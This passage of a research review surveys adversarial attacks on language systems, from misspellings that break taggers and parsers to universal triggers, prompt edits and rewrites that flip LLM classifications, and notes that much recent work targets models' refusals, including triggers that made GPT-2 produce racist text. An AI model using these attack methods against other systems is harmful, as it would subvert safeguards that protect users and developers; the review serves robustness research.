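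The edits came from a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked, and each report received up to 1, 4 or 16 of them. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each summary reflected the edits, preserved the unedited facts and added anything unsupported. With the more detailed of two prompts, the results included:

| Model | Preserved unedited facts | Added unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
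| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.6% | 35.3% |
| MedGemma | 67.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | below 50% | 60.7% |

GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the edits in 39.9% of cases, partly in 42.0% and not at all in the other 18%. They missed 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms and 22.3% of changes to how certain the diagnosis was, but only 8.1% of changes to the disease itself. A patient might therefore learn the right condition but be misled about where it is or how sure the radiologist was.

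Some of these misses may be faithful rewordings, because a program searched the judge's list of differences for the altered term and allowed only for plurals and similar variants. The figures for unsupported content come only from summaries of altered reports, so they do not show how much of it the edits caused. The unsupported content also varies in seriousness. When Paschali and colleagues classified 100 such additions by hand, 45 were recommendations for follow-up care and only two were invented diseases.

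The scores also depend on who judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5's agreement with two radiologists was 0.55 and 0.56, and the radiologists' agreement with each other was only 0.53.

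## Attacks on tagging, parsing and entity recognition

A summary or a reply can be correct in many forms, but a tagger's output has one label for each word, and a program can check every label. The difficulty for an attacker lies in the input, because replacing a word can change which labels are correct. The sentences in this example are made up:

| Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
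| The | baby | was | asleep |
| Determiner | Noun | Auxiliary | Adjective |
| The | baby | was | sleeping |
| Determiner | Noun | Auxiliary | Verb |

When replacing "asleep" with "sleeping" leaves a sentence's meaning unchanged, a sentiment classifier should treat both versions alike. A tagger should label the two words differently, because "asleep" is an adjective and "sleeping" is a verb. An attacker who scores the tagger's output for the new sentence against the original labels will count the correct tag for "sleeping" as an error.

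Word swaps designed to fool classifiers often change the tags of words in the sentence too. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* analyses 2,130 one-word substitutions that fooled misinformation classifiers. An automatic tagger assigned the same tags before and after the swap in only 43.8% of them, although some of the differences may be the tagger's mistakes.

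The problem is worse for dependency parsers, which build a tree by linking each word to its "head", the word it depends on. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, give the example of a gradient attack that changes "I am a writer" to "I fires a writer". Even if the grammar is corrected to "I fire a writer", the sentence has a different tree, in which "writer" is the object of a verb. The attack cannot take a second step, because computing the parser's loss requires the correct tree, which is no longer known.

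An attack on a dependency parser may change a sentence's meaning, for example by replacing "cat" with "dog", as long as the structure stays the same. Attacks on semantic parsers, which turn a sentence into a logical form, must instead preserve the meaning but may change the grammar. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) requires the altered sentence to have exactly the same meaning as the original, so that the correct output stays the same.

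### Random misspellings

Misspellings mostly leave the correct tag unchanged, since a reader who recovers the word also recovers its tag. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017), the morphological tagging study that Belinkov and Glass named, used three kinds of misspelling: swapping neighbouring letters, scrambling the middle letters of every word, and replacing letters with random characters.

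A neural tagger that read single characters was about 95% accurate on clean English text. Accuracy fell to about 80% with scrambled words, with swaps at a rate of 10%, or with random replacements at the same rate. Training on the same kind of noise raised accuracy above 90% with little loss on clean text. Training on swaps also raised accuracy on scrambled words by about ten points but slightly lowered it on random replacements. Training on a mixture of all three kinds protected against each. Results for German were similar overall, although the German data had 681 distinct combinations of tag and features, compared with 119 in the English data.

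Heigold and colleagues also tested translation from German into English, with swaps and replacements at only half the rate. These are the BLEU scores:

| Source text | System that reads word fragments | System that reads characters | Character system trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31.6 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| 5% swapped | 19.8 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| 5% replaced | 16.1 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 | 20.0 |

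Scrambling lowered the character-based translator's BLEU score by more than 80% but lowered the tagger's accuracy by only about a sixth. The measures are not equivalent, since one wrong word spoils several of the word sequences that BLEU counts. Tagging is probably also easier under noise, because neighbouring words often reveal the class of a word that the tagger cannot recognise.

The noise was random, as in Sakaguchi and colleagues' study, and it only partly avoided the label problem. In one example, a swap turned "the total on my receipt" into "the total no my receipt". "No" is a real word with a different tag, but keeping the label of "on" is reasonable because most readers would notice the typo.

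### Keeping the tree fixed

In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) attacked parsers by replacing words, trying to keep the correct parse tree unchanged. They used BERT to generate replacements that fit the context and kept only those with the same part of speech as the original word. They never replaced pronouns, articles, conjunctions, numerals or punctuation, because these either have few substitutes or are hard to replace without disrupting the sentence's structure. In one example, replacing "stock" with "exchange" in "The link between the futures and stock markets ripped apart" made the parser assign the wrong head to four words.

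The black-box version ranks words by hiding each in turn and measuring the fall in the parser's accuracy. The white-box version uses the parser's scores for possible links. If s(h, m) is the score for linking the word m to its correct head h, the attack computes

F = Σₘ max(s(h, m) − s(best wrong head, m), −ε)

where ε is a safety margin, as in Seq2Sick. A low F means that wrong heads are close to winning or have already won. The attack picks the word whose embedding has the largest gradient of F, shifts the embedding in the direction that lowers F, and substitutes the candidate nearest to the shifted position.

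Zheng and colleagues allowed changes to up to 15% of the words in sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English text. Accuracy here is the share of words linked to the correct head:

| What the parser reads | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, black-box | Success rate, black-box | Accuracy after, white-box | Success rate, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 95.5% | 88.7% | 51% | 80.4% | 77% |
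| Words and tags | 95.6% | 89.9% | 44% | 83.8% | 69% |
| Characters | 95.7% | 85.9% | 60% | 83.3% | 64% |

The success rates look high partly because an attack counts as a success if it causes one new wrong head anywhere in a sentence, not counting links that touch a replaced word. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage. Giving the parser the tags as well as the words helped it resist the attack, probably because the attack doesn't change the tags.

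Replacing a word with another that has the same part-of-speech tag can still change the correct parse tree. In "She read the letter to Tom", the phrase "to Tom" can depend on "read", but if the preposition "from" replaces "to", the phrase "from Tom" naturally depends on "letter". Zheng and colleagues did not change prepositions in their main attack. In a separate test that changed only prepositions, the white-box success rate against the word-based parser was 87%, compared with 37% for adjectives. Some of those successes may be cases where the replacement changed the sentence's structure and the parser analyzed the new structure correctly.

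Three researchers with parsing experience checked 100 examples from each version of the main attack. By majority vote, 80% of the white-box examples and 75% of the black-box examples kept their original structure. If those samples are typical, 20% to 25% of the attack's examples are invalid.

A second attack by Zheng and colleagues avoids much of this problem by changing one phrase and counting errors only in another. The correct links inside the second phrase should stay the same, even though the structure of the altered phrase may change. One of their sentences begins "In a stock-index arbitrage sell program" and ends "to lock in a price difference". By altering only the opening phrase, the attack could make the parser link "difference" to "in" instead of "lock".

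By changing up to three words, the white-box version of the attack succeeded against the word-based parser on 40% of suitable sentences. The rate was 29% when at least one word had to separate the two phrases. The attack could substitute any word in the vocabulary, so many of the altered sentences may be nonsense. The results still show that a local change to a sentence can cause errors elsewhere in its parse tree.

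### Stricter checks on parser attacks

Wang, Che and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, argued that using BERT's suggested words and checking their tags was not enough to keep sentences grammatical. In one example, Zheng and colleagues' attack changed "Most of those freed had spent at least 25 years in prison" to "Most of those freed were spent at least 25 years in prison". Wang and colleagues' own attack replaced "freed" with "emancipated", which keeps the sentence grammatical.

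They took candidates from BERT, counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet and a database of basic units of meaning, then applied four filters. Adding the filters one at a time had this effect on a word-based parser:

| Filters | Success rate | Parser's accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech | 89% | 72.2% |
| Also a similar embedding | 75% | 79.9% |
| Also no new grammatical errors | 71% | 81.5% |
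| Also nearly as fluent, according to a language model | 44% | 89.0% |

Only 1.9% of BERT's suggestions passed all four filters, compared with about 10% of the neighbours in the embedding space. Human judges found that 85% of the final examples kept their structure, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reported 75%. Judges also found the new attack's sentences more fluent in 80% of comparisons.

Stricter rules halved the parser attack's success rate, a smaller drop than Morris and colleagues found with TextFooler. The comparison favors the parser attack, though, because causing one wrong link in a sentence is easier than flipping the label of a whole review.

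Some of the attack's remaining success comes from substitute words that the parser never saw in training. In a test on a slightly different version of the treebank, the attack succeeded on 55.3% of sentences, but on only 45.5% when every substitute had to come from the parser's training data. Training on adversarial versions of the whole training set lowered the success rate against a parser built on RoBERTa from 46.1% to 29.5% and left accuracy on clean text almost unchanged.

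### Using other parsers as judges

Han and colleagues did not try to keep the tree fixed. Their attack writes a new sentence and uses two other parsers, B and C, to estimate its correct tree. If B and C agree with each other but not with the victim, A, the victim is probably wrong. The score for an altered sentence is

score = agreement(B, C) − agreement(A, B) − agreement(A, C)

If all three parsers choose the same heads for a ten-word sentence, each pair's agreement is 1 and the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If B and C still agree on every word but A differs from them on three, the score rises to 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4.

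Han and colleagues trained a sequence-to-sequence model to write sentences that score well, with extra rewards for fluency and for similarity to the original. After training, the model produces altered sentences without querying the victim again. They tested it on parsing and on part-of-speech tagging, and also had people check 50 of the sentences for each task. The table gives the percentage of sentences with at least one error:

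| Sentences | Parsing, other parsers as judges | Parsing, human judges | Tagging, other taggers as judges | Tagging, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40.7% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Simple gradient attack | 67.4% | 64% | 71.6% | 16% |
| Han and colleagues' attack | 89.0% | 72% | 89.0% | 52% |

The first row, for unaltered sentences, is the baseline for the others. More than 40% of these sentences count as successful attacks by this measure, because ordinary parsers and taggers make mistakes and one mistake is enough. The figures are therefore not attack success rates in the usual sense.

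The automatic judges were also much less reliable for tagging than for parsing. For the simple attack, the share of sentences with errors was more than four times as high when measured by the judges as when checked by people. If two judges make the same mistake, the method marks a correct victim as wrong. Han and colleagues chose judges of different designs to reduce this risk. When they used three parsers of the same design, the human-checked success rate fell from 72% to 64%.

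Some of the errors are unmistakable. The attack turned "Market crumbled" into a sentence beginning "The market went", and the victim model labelled the determiner "The" as a proper noun. That label is wrong even though the new sentence has lost the original's meaning.

### Attacks on entity recognition

Named-entity recognition finds names in a text and labels them as people, places, organisations and so on. In *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023) object to attack methods borrowed from sentence classification because these can create, remove or change entities, which they call "label shift". In their example, an attack replaces "Sydney" with "soccer" in a phrase about the 2000 Sydney Paralympics. The system no longer finds a place name, which is correct because the attack has removed it.

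An attack on entity recognition can leave the correct labels unchanged by altering only the words around the entity. *Breaking BERT* (2021) gives the example "The Republic of China bought flowers". When "purchased" replaced "bought", the system recognised only "China" as a place and missed the start of the name. This is clearly a mistake, but the paper counts the attack as only a partial success.

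Yang and colleagues instead copy the first or last word of an entity to another part of the sentence. Their attack, ViBA, never inserts the copy inside an entity or within two words of one, where it might form a new name. It counts either of two results as a success:

- The labels of words away from the copy change. For example, a system stopped recognising "Paul Fischer" as a person after the attack put an extra "Fischer" at the start of the sentence.
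- The label of the copy changes when the attack hides the original entity. A system labelled a stray "South" as a place, but stopped doing so when the attack masked "South Korea" elsewhere in the sentence.

ViBA succeeded on 55% to 73% of sentences in two English data sets and on 86% to 93% in two Chinese ones. On one English set, it succeeded on 70.0% of sentences against RoBERTa, compared with 55.0% and 17.1% for two earlier methods.

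These rates depend heavily on the second criterion. In that English set, 52.6% of entities met it and only 17.1% met the first. A stray "South" has no clear correct label, so labelling it differently depending on the rest of the sentence is odd but not clearly an error. The earlier methods had no such alternative way to succeed. ViBA also compares the new labels with the system's original output rather than with human labels, so a change could correct an old mistake. The first criterion avoids most label shift, but the evidence for ViBA's large lead is weak.

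### Two benchmarks with low-level tasks

Two studies deliberately included low-level tasks alongside classification. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced random characters with similar-looking ones, such as accented letters. They tested four tasks: converting spelling into pronunciation, part-of-speech tagging, chunking (grouping words into phrases) and detecting toxic comments.

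The pronunciation task was affected most, with its score falling by 40% when 10% of the characters were altered. Three taggers fell below 60% of their original accuracy when 40% of the characters were altered, and chunking did even worse. Toxic comment detection lost 30% of its score only when 90% of the characters were altered. People copying out altered sentences recovered at least 93% of the characters, even when 80% had been changed.

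The ranking suggests that attacks do more harm when a task labels smaller units of text. Changing a letter directly affects one sound, whereas a toxic comment may still contain several other insults after one is altered. But Eger and colleagues warn that the tasks are scored differently. Guessing earns a toxicity score of 0.5, so that score cannot easily fall by much more than half. The pronunciation score is the inverse of an error measure, so a 40% fall means that errors rose by two-thirds, which can happen quickly if there were few at first.

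Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tried a wider range of character edits on RoBERTa, including removing vowels, inserting punctuation inside words, cutting off last letters and respelling words by sound. They did not join neighbouring words in the tagging test because a joined word has no proper tag, so the label problem can affect character edits too.

Averaging their results for the nine edits used on all three tasks gives a fairer comparison:

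| Task | Unaltered | Guessing | 20% of words attacked | 80% of words attacked | Share of the lead over guessing lost at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 96.7% | 16% | 85.0% | 49.9% | 58% |
| Entailment (accuracy) | 90.4% | 33% | 73.5% | 50.6% | 69% |
| Toxic comments (score from 0 to 1) | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 36% |

Tagging lost the most accuracy under heavy attack, but entailment lost a larger share of its advantage over guessing and was also hurt more by light attack. Toxic comment detection was again the most robust. Low-level tasks are therefore not always the most fragile, and the two classification tasks, entailment and toxic comment detection, differ more from each other in robustness than entailment does from tagging.

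However, tagging was the hardest to defend. Training on every edit except the one used in the test recovered an average of 4 points for tagging, 10 for entailment and 9 for toxic comments. This may be because a tagger has to label every damaged word, while a classifier can rely more on the words that are still recognizable.

### Fading tasks or useful tests?

Attacks on these tasks were rare in counts of published papers, and one possible reason is that the tasks have become less important. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that most leading parsers of the time took predicted tags as input, so a tagging error could spread to the parse. Large language models can answer a question or translate a text without an explicit tagging step. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) examines entity recognition as a task for generative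 models.

This reading may help explain a lack of interest now, but it doesn't explain the early years well. Attacks on taggers and parsers were already scarce in 2017 and 2018, when other systems still depended on their output. Zheng and colleagues knew of no earlier adversarial examples for parsing when they published in 2020.

Alternatively, these tasks may remain useful because their errors are easy to locate. A wrong tag or link points to particular words, whereas a wrong sentiment label does not show which part of a review the classifier misread. The best evidence is the attack on separate phrases, which shows where an error starts and how far it spreads.

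Recent robustness studies use tags mostly to analyse failures on other tasks. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) investigates why real typing errors harmed models more in English than in other languages on an entailment test. Tagging showed that the English errors fell on verbs almost twice as often, which may explain part of the gap. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) uses tags to describe which words translation models attend to when they handle errors.

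This work only partly supports the second reading. It shows that grammatical labels are still useful for diagnosis, but researchers can use a tagger this way without attacking it.

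## Language models that perform tasks by generating text

A large language model can tag a sentence, classify a review, translate a letter or answer a question in the same way, by reading an instruction and writing text. This makes attacks on classifiers harder to distinguish from attacks on text generators. For example, a user might ask a chat model whether a review is positive or negative, and an attacker might swap a word in the review for a synonym that makes the model write the wrong answer. The model generates text, but the task is still classification, and a program can still check the answer. For these models, whether the researchers checked a label or free text therefore matters more than what kind of system the attack targets.

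### Universal triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used one method to attack classifiers, reading comprehension systems and a text generator. The method searches for triggers, which are short strings that cause a chosen output when added to any input. Finding a trigger requires access to a model's parameters, but anyone can then use it without first querying the model they attack.

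The search minimises

average over inputs x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where t is the trigger, (t; x) is the input with the trigger in front, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and L is the model's loss on that output. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the". It averages the gradients over a batch of inputs, uses HotFlip's score to find better words for each position, and keeps the combination with the lowest loss. It then repeats this with another batch. Only the loss changes from task to task.

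Adding the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search for triggers excluded words that express sentiment, so the correct label stayed the same.

Wallace and colleagues attacked entailment by putting one word before the second sentence of each pair. Adding "nobody" lowered one system's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. Adding "nobody" could change the right answer, but "championship", which negates nothing, also lowered accuracy, to 0.8%. The researchers traced the failures to the training data, in which the added words occur mostly with one label.

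For reading comprehension, the researchers built each trigger around a false answer and counted an attack as successful only if the system gave exactly that answer. A trigger containing "new york" worked on 46.7% of "where" questions against BiDAF, one of the systems Jia and Liang attacked. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and changing nothing else raised this to 49.2%. BiDAF seemed to pick out any place name with the right words around it. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" questions worked every time.

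The text generator was GPT-2, a language model that continues a user's text. The researchers aimed for racist statements in general rather than one exact output, because a strong language model continues each text differently. They read 100 outputs and judged 63% of them explicitly racist. The search was the same for all three tasks, but a program could score only the first two.

### Editing the instruction

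Later researchers applied older attacks to language models that follow instructions. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used seven attacks to edit the instruction and left the data unchanged. Their benchmark was originally called PromptBench, now the name of a broader software library that includes the same seven attacks (*PromptBench*, 2023).

An edit to an instruction can affect the answer to every input that follows it. For an instruction P and a set of inputs x with correct answers y, the attack looks for the permitted edit δ that maximises

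Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y)

where [P + δ, x] is the edited instruction followed by an input. Zhu and colleagues wanted to imitate mistakes that users might make, and measured the damage as

drop = 1 − (score with the edited instruction ÷ score with the original)

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, for example, is a drop of 25%. The average drops for each kind of edit were:

| What the attack edits | How | Average drop |
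|---|---|---|
| Characters | TextBugger / DeepWordBug | 21% / 17% |
| Words | TextFooler / BERT-Attack | 31% / 33% |
| Sentences | Adds random strings / adds phrases such as "and true is true" | 12% / 11% |
| Meaning | Uses instructions written in six other languages and translated into English | 22% |

The paper's introduction gives 39% for word edits, but its detailed results support 33%. Some of this damage may come from changes in the instructions' meaning, since TextFooler and BERT-Attack often change the meaning of a review and could do the same to an instruction. In a human study, at least 85% of participants found the edited instructions acceptable. Zhu and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they left out the unacceptable ones.

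The benchmark also allows a rare comparison between labels and free text, because the same attacks target the same models on both. Averaging the published results over data sets gives these drops by task:

| Task | All five models attacked directly | The three models tested on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 26% | 8% |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 34% | 17% |
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 32% | 12% |
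| Entailment | 34% | 12% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 20% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 12% | 12% |
| Translation | 13% | 13% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 26% |

Classification looks much more fragile than translation in the middle column mostly because two models, Vicuna and Llama 2, are missing from the last three rows. Zhu and colleagues left them out because their output on those tasks was meaningless even before the attacks. They were also by far the most fragile models, with average drops of 69% and 51%. For the other three (Flan-T5-large, UL2 and ChatGPT), translation performance fell about as much as performance on most of the classification tasks.

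Even these figures are not fully comparable, because a slightly wrong translation keeps most of its BLEU score while a wrong label scores zero. So the results do not show that either kind of output is easier to attack.

GPT-4's performance dropped by only 8% on average, but Zhu and colleagues did not attack it directly because of the cost. They reused instructions they had edited to attack ChatGPT, and such edits transferred poorly between models. Adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%.

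### Typing errors and newer models

PromptRobust tested models from 2023 or earlier, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changes in spacing still lowered the accuracy of newer models by several points, even for the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models with publicly available parameters.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering. Accuracy on clean text was about 91% in both modes. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points, the largest loss among the leading models tested. Reasoning gave no protection against these typos, as with Akimitsu's irrelevant passages.

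Performance in that test fell most on arithmetic word problems, which fits the large drop for mathematics in PromptRobust. It fell least on yes-or-no questions, but this may partly be because a model that misreads such a question can still guess correctly half the time. The sample was also small, at 100 examples.

The errors in these tests follow fixed rules, so the results do not show how much damage an attacker could do by searching for the worst edit.

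### Labels that a language model writes

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues made such a search in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025). They attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four classification tasks, using language models to rewrite each message, check its similarity to the original and try again for up to eight rounds. These are the success rates of the more elaborate of their two attacks:

| Task | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
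|---|---|---|
| Spam, text messages | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Spam, second data set | 61.3% | 47.4% |
| Hateful or offensive speech | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| Fake news | 100% | 65.5% |

In an older attack, a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without feedback from the target model's answers. This attack succeeded on at most 1.15% of messages. Modern models resisted these edits but were vulnerable to rewrites tailored to their answers.

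The highest rates are also the most doubtful, because a language model judged whether each rewrite stayed close to the original, and its judgments were unreliable. If a rewrite removes the abuse from a hateful comment, a model that no longer labels it hateful is right. When Sultana and colleagues inspected the simpler attack's spam results, they found that Llama had given high similarity scores to many rewrites that kept only fragments of the message.

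Whole-sentence rewriting also did better than word and character edits against automated fact-checkers. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that look up evidence for a claim and label it true or false. Their rewrites misled three systems based on language models in 20% to 40% of cases, with at most ten queries per claim. Word and character attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, succeeded in at most 3.9% of cases.

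That comparison favours the rewrites because the older attacks need confidence scores, which the fact-checkers do not provide. Bethany and colleagues had to run the older attacks on a substitute model and hope the results transferred. Even so, the ranking of units is the reverse of PromptRobust's, where word edits did the most harm and sentence edits the least. PromptRobust's sentence edits only added irrelevant text, but a language model can now rephrase a whole claim, which makes paraphrase attacks much easier to automate than they were in 2018.

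#### Answers outside the list

A conventional classifier has to choose from its list of labels, but a language model can write something else. Asked to choose among six emotions that include "joy", it may answer "happy". TDOA, the attack by Wang and colleagues that also targeted commercial translators, was designed for such cases. With one query per text, it had these success rates:

| Model | Six emotions | Five degrees of sentiment |
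|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 50.8% |

When the attack could try five altered texts and needed only one to work, its success rate rose to 56–81%. Having GPT-4o paraphrase each text before classification reduced the success rate for a single try, but only to 21–44%.

TDOA counts an attack as successful if the new label differs from the old one. A change from "joy" to "happy" would count even though both answers are right, and so would a change from "positive" to "very positive", which a synonym can easily justify. TDOA's success rates are therefore closer to a measure of inconsistency than to a count of errors.

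Chat models can also refuse to answer, which is neither a right label nor a wrong one. *PivotAttack* (2026), which swaps words to change sentiment labels, excluded refusals by the Qwen and Gemma models from its results. The attack's success rate would be higher if refusals were counted as model errors and lower if they were counted as failed attacks.

#### Altering benchmark questions

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues avoided both problems in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025). They used 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and limited each model's output to a single token, A, B, C or D. They also recorded the probability of each letter. In effect, this turned the text generator into a classifier, so they could run standard attacks from TextAttack.

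They asked whether someone could alter a benchmark so that one model did badly and its rivals did not. The table gives each model's accuracy when it was the target:

| Target | Before | After word edits (BAE) | After character edits (DeepWordBug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 61% |

Word edits did at least as much damage as character edits in every case. Word edits aimed at Qwen2-7B dropped it from first place to well behind Llama, which scored 60% on the same altered questions. When Dubrovsky and colleagues also required the other two models to keep answering correctly, they could lower Mistral's accuracy to 46% without harming either of the others.

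BAE is a questionable choice for this purpose. People labelled the film reviews it altered little better than chance, and changing a word in an exam question can change the correct answer. But if the other models still choose the original answer, it is probably still correct. The selective version of the attack is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the target than the ordinary version.

### RL-ATTACK: entailment and open-ended replies

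In *RL-ATTACK* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested one attack on both classifiers and text generators. TextFooler and BERT-Attack choose words the same way for every model they attack, whereas RL-ATTACK uses reinforcement learning to learn which replacements work against a particular model. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for each.

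During training, the attacker replaces words at random positions and receives the reward

r = C(y|x) − C(y|x′)

where C is the victim's confidence in the correct label y, x is the original text and x′ is the altered one. If the victim's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6, and the attacker becomes more likely to choose that replacement in a similar context. It needs the victim's confidence scores but not its gradients. In the attack itself, it selects the three most influential tokens and tries up to 40 replacements for each.

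The entailment victims were BERT classifiers rather than chat models. On SNLI, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy after | Average queries | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 13 | 5.1% |
| The same attack without training | 5.7% | 18 | 6.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 5.7% | 16 | 12.4% |
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 18.5% |

Accuracy after the attack was even lower on MultiNLI, at 0.8% to 0.9%. But TextFooler (2019) did nearly as well on SNLI, so RL-ATTACK's main advance is that it needs fewer queries and smaller edits. Training explains only part of its success, since the untrained version was already strong.

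In one example, the attack replaced the full stop after "those people" with the letter "g". The classifier had correctly predicted "entailment" with 92% confidence, but after the change it predicted "neutral" with 58% confidence. The new prediction is clearly wrong, because any reader would ignore the stray letter.

Some of RL-ATTACK's other successes may be less clear. Its reward can include a term for similarity of meaning, but Chen and colleagues gave that term no weight in the final version. They also set no explicit limit on grammatical errors, and none of their four measures relies on human readers. Li and colleagues found that people were less accurate on entailment pairs that BERT-Attack had altered, so some of the "errors" RL-ATTACK causes may be correct answers to a changed question.

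The second half of the paper tests "generative Q&A" with prompts that ask for harmful content. "Accuracy" here means the share of replies that an automatic judge classifies as safe, not the share that are correct. The paper therefore has no figure for wrong answers to ordinary questions equivalent to the 2% figure for entailment. Success varied widely between models and, for one model, between the two judges.

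### When the output is free text

Few studies of these attacks evaluate ordinary free text, and those that do often measure the effect with a number. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) edits characters, words and sentences in scientific papers that language models then review. The reviews are free text, but the study measures the attack partly by how far it shifts the accompanying scores. A score shift is easy to detect, although it does not show whether the review's criticisms have become less accurate.

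*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) compares the texts that models generate from original and altered articles. Its edits include synonyms, paraphrases, and misspellings combined with deleted words. The deletions can remove facts, in which case the output should change.

TDOA shows that results on labels and free text are hard to compare even when the attack is the same. It measures success on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by how often the label changes, and on commercial translators by how far BLEU falls. A fall in BLEU could come from a few ruined translations or from harmless rewording in many.

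Attacking a model by trial and error also takes more computation when the model writes a summary than when it gives a one-letter answer, because it has to run again for every token it writes. *AdvSumm* (2025) therefore calls the repeated querying used by BERT-Attack infeasible for text generation, but that is too strong, since Morpheus attacks translation models by repeated querying.

### From wrong answers to prohibited ones

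Since chat models became common, much of the research has instead aimed to make them produce content that their developers trained them to refuse. An adversarial example used to mean an input that led a model to a wrong answer, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) write in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* that for large language models it is "typically a prompt that elicits content the model is aligned to refuse".

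Their survey covers attacks that use diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. They found four such attacks on text systems, three against language models' refusals and one against conventional classifiers. They call work on classifiers "essentially uncultivated" by comparison. They also note that recent surveys of adversarial testing of language models list hundreds of attacks.

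"Uncultivated" applies only to diffusion-based attacks, and four papers are too few to show a trend. Other attacks on classifiers continue to appear, even if research on classifiers now receives a smaller share of attention. Examples from 2026 include *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, PivotAttack, and *SEP-Attack*. *SEP-Attack* transfers attacks from substitute models to BERT and older networks, and is also tried on large language models.

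Work on refusals has grown, but it does not fill the old gap in work on text generation. An attack on a refusal obtains output that the developer wanted to prevent, rather than spoiling output that the user wanted, as an attack on a translator does. Zhu and colleagues draw the same distinction, stressing that their edited instructions imitate users' mistakes and are not meant to produce harmful text.

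Researchers also score attacks on refusals differently from attacks on translations and summaries. They can label a reply as a refusal or not, which is something like a classifier's output, though the judge may get it wrong, whereas a summary's faithfulness is harder to reduce to a yes-or-no label. If attacks on refusals were counted as attacks on text generation, classification might no longer be the most attacked kind of task, while attacks on ordinary translations and summaries might still be scarce.

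## Why classifiers were attacked more than text generators

Researchers attacked text generators less often than classifiers, though generators' outputs were easy to change. Cheng and colleagues report that an earlier method could change 98.8% of translations and 76.2% of summaries by altering one word of the source. But a changed output may still be correct, and how hard that is to judge depends on the task.

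### What counts as success for one edit

Suppose an attacker replaces "late" with "delayed" in the sentence "The train was late, so we missed the concert." This made-up example shows what would count as a success on each task:

| Task | Correct output after the edit | A clear failure | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | Negative, as before | Positive | Compare two labels |
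| Reading comprehension ("Why did they miss the concert?") | "The train was delayed", no longer "The train was late" | "The concert" | Update the stored answer, then compare |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Perhaps a verb tag for "delayed", where "late" had an adjective tag | A verb tag for "train" | Relabel the new word, then compare the tags |
| Translation | The same translation as before, or one with a different word for "delayed" | A sentence about a late concert | Ask a bilingual reader, or rely on a score such as BLEU |
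| Summarisation | "We missed the concert", "A late train made us miss a concert", and many others | "We enjoyed the concert" | Read the text and the summary |

In every row except the first, changing the input may also change the correct output, or several outputs may be correct, so the old answer is not a reliable standard for judging the model's new output.

The criterion that Michel and colleagues proposed for translation, under which the output must lose a larger share of its meaning than the source, makes the difference clearer. They note that it also works for classification if the output score is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The damage d from a flipped label is then always (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, so the condition

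s(x, x′) + d > 1

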